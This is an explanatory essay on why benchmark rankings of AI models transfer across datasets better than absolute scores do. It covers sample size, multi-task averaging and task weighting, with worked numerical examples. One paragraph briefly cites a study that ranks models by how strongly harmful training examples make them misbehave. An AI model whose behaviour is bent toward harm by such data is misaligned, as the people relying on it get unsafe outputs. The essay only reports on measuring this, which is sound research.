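Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that accuracies seldom carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while the order of the models often does. He argues that we should expect less of scores and more of rankings, which on this view are the main scientific product of benchmarks. The institute published the argument as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which Hardt has since expanded into a book. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents his view that benchmarks are broken but can be repaired.

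The best evidence comes from image classification. When researchers collected a new set of test pictures for ImageNet, accuracies fell by about 12 points but the models' ranking hardly changed. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, with noisy pictures and labels from the web, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. Accuracies were much lower, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) likewise found that changing the mix of test data affected rankings less than absolute scores.

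The redrawn sets seem to contradict this, since the order did not hold even though only the draw changed. Sample size explains much of the conflict. ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures, enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 points if the models' results correlate at 0.5. With 100 questions, the detectable difference is almost 13 points. The designs in the ImageNot study also represent years of progress, whereas many of the models on BLINK were nearly tied. A ranking does not distinguish a lead of 0.1 points from one of ten, so it can change completely when the scores barely move.

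Salaudeen and Hardt also trained every design on the new data before testing it. Language models come already trained on different and mostly unknown texts, and some have seen more material like the test than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report that language benchmarks often give contradictory rankings, even when they test similar skills. They propose training every model on the same examples of a task before testing it on that task. This compares the models' potential more fairly, but a company that will use a model as it comes needs the ranking without the extra training.

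Hardt does not extend the claim to suites of many tasks, where even adding a weak model can change the winner. Suppose a suite ranks models by their average place over five tasks. A beats B on three tasks and loses to B on two, so A leads with an average place of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a third model, C, joins and comes last on the three tasks that A wins, but falls between B and A on the other two. A's average place worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores instead of the places avoids this.

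### When the weights decide the order

Systems with different strengths can change places without any sampling error at all. Suppose the company compares its system with one from another supplier, and knows both systems' success chances exactly:

| Kind of task | Company's system | Other supplier's system |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 80% |
| Moderate | 60% | 60% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% |
| Weighted by the company's work | 74% | 72% |
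| All three kinds weighted equally | 57% | 67% |

The company's system is better for its present work, and the other is better for a firm that divides its work equally among the three kinds, so both rankings are correct. A benchmark of a million tasks would leave little doubt about either ranking, but the two would still differ because they weight the three kinds of work differently.

A model's rank can vary widely between datasets in the same suite. In the summarization tests of *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on some datasets and 27th on others. The rankings for Swiss court decisions and German ministry publications correlated at only 0.46. Part of that disagreement may be noise, since the order of similarly capable models on a small dataset is partly random. Repeating the tests with new items from each dataset would show how much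 of the disagreement remains.

Averaging over many datasets can produce a stable ranking even when individual datasets disagree. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks models by how strongly harmful training examples affect their behaviour, using thirteen sets of examples. The rankings from two of these sets correlated at only 0.33. But when any one set was left out, the resulting ranking still correlated with the overall ranking at 0.905 or higher, so no single set determines the result. Leaving out one set is a weak test of whether thirteen new sets would give the same ranking, because twelve of the original sets remain each time.

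If one system does better than another on every kind of task, no choice of weights can reverse their order. If each system leads on some kinds, an evaluator can calculate the weights at which they tie. In the example, with moderate tasks fixed at 30% of the work, the systems tie when hard tasks make up 14%. Hard tasks are now 10% of the company's work, so the company should prefer the other supplier's system if it expects that share to rise above 14%.
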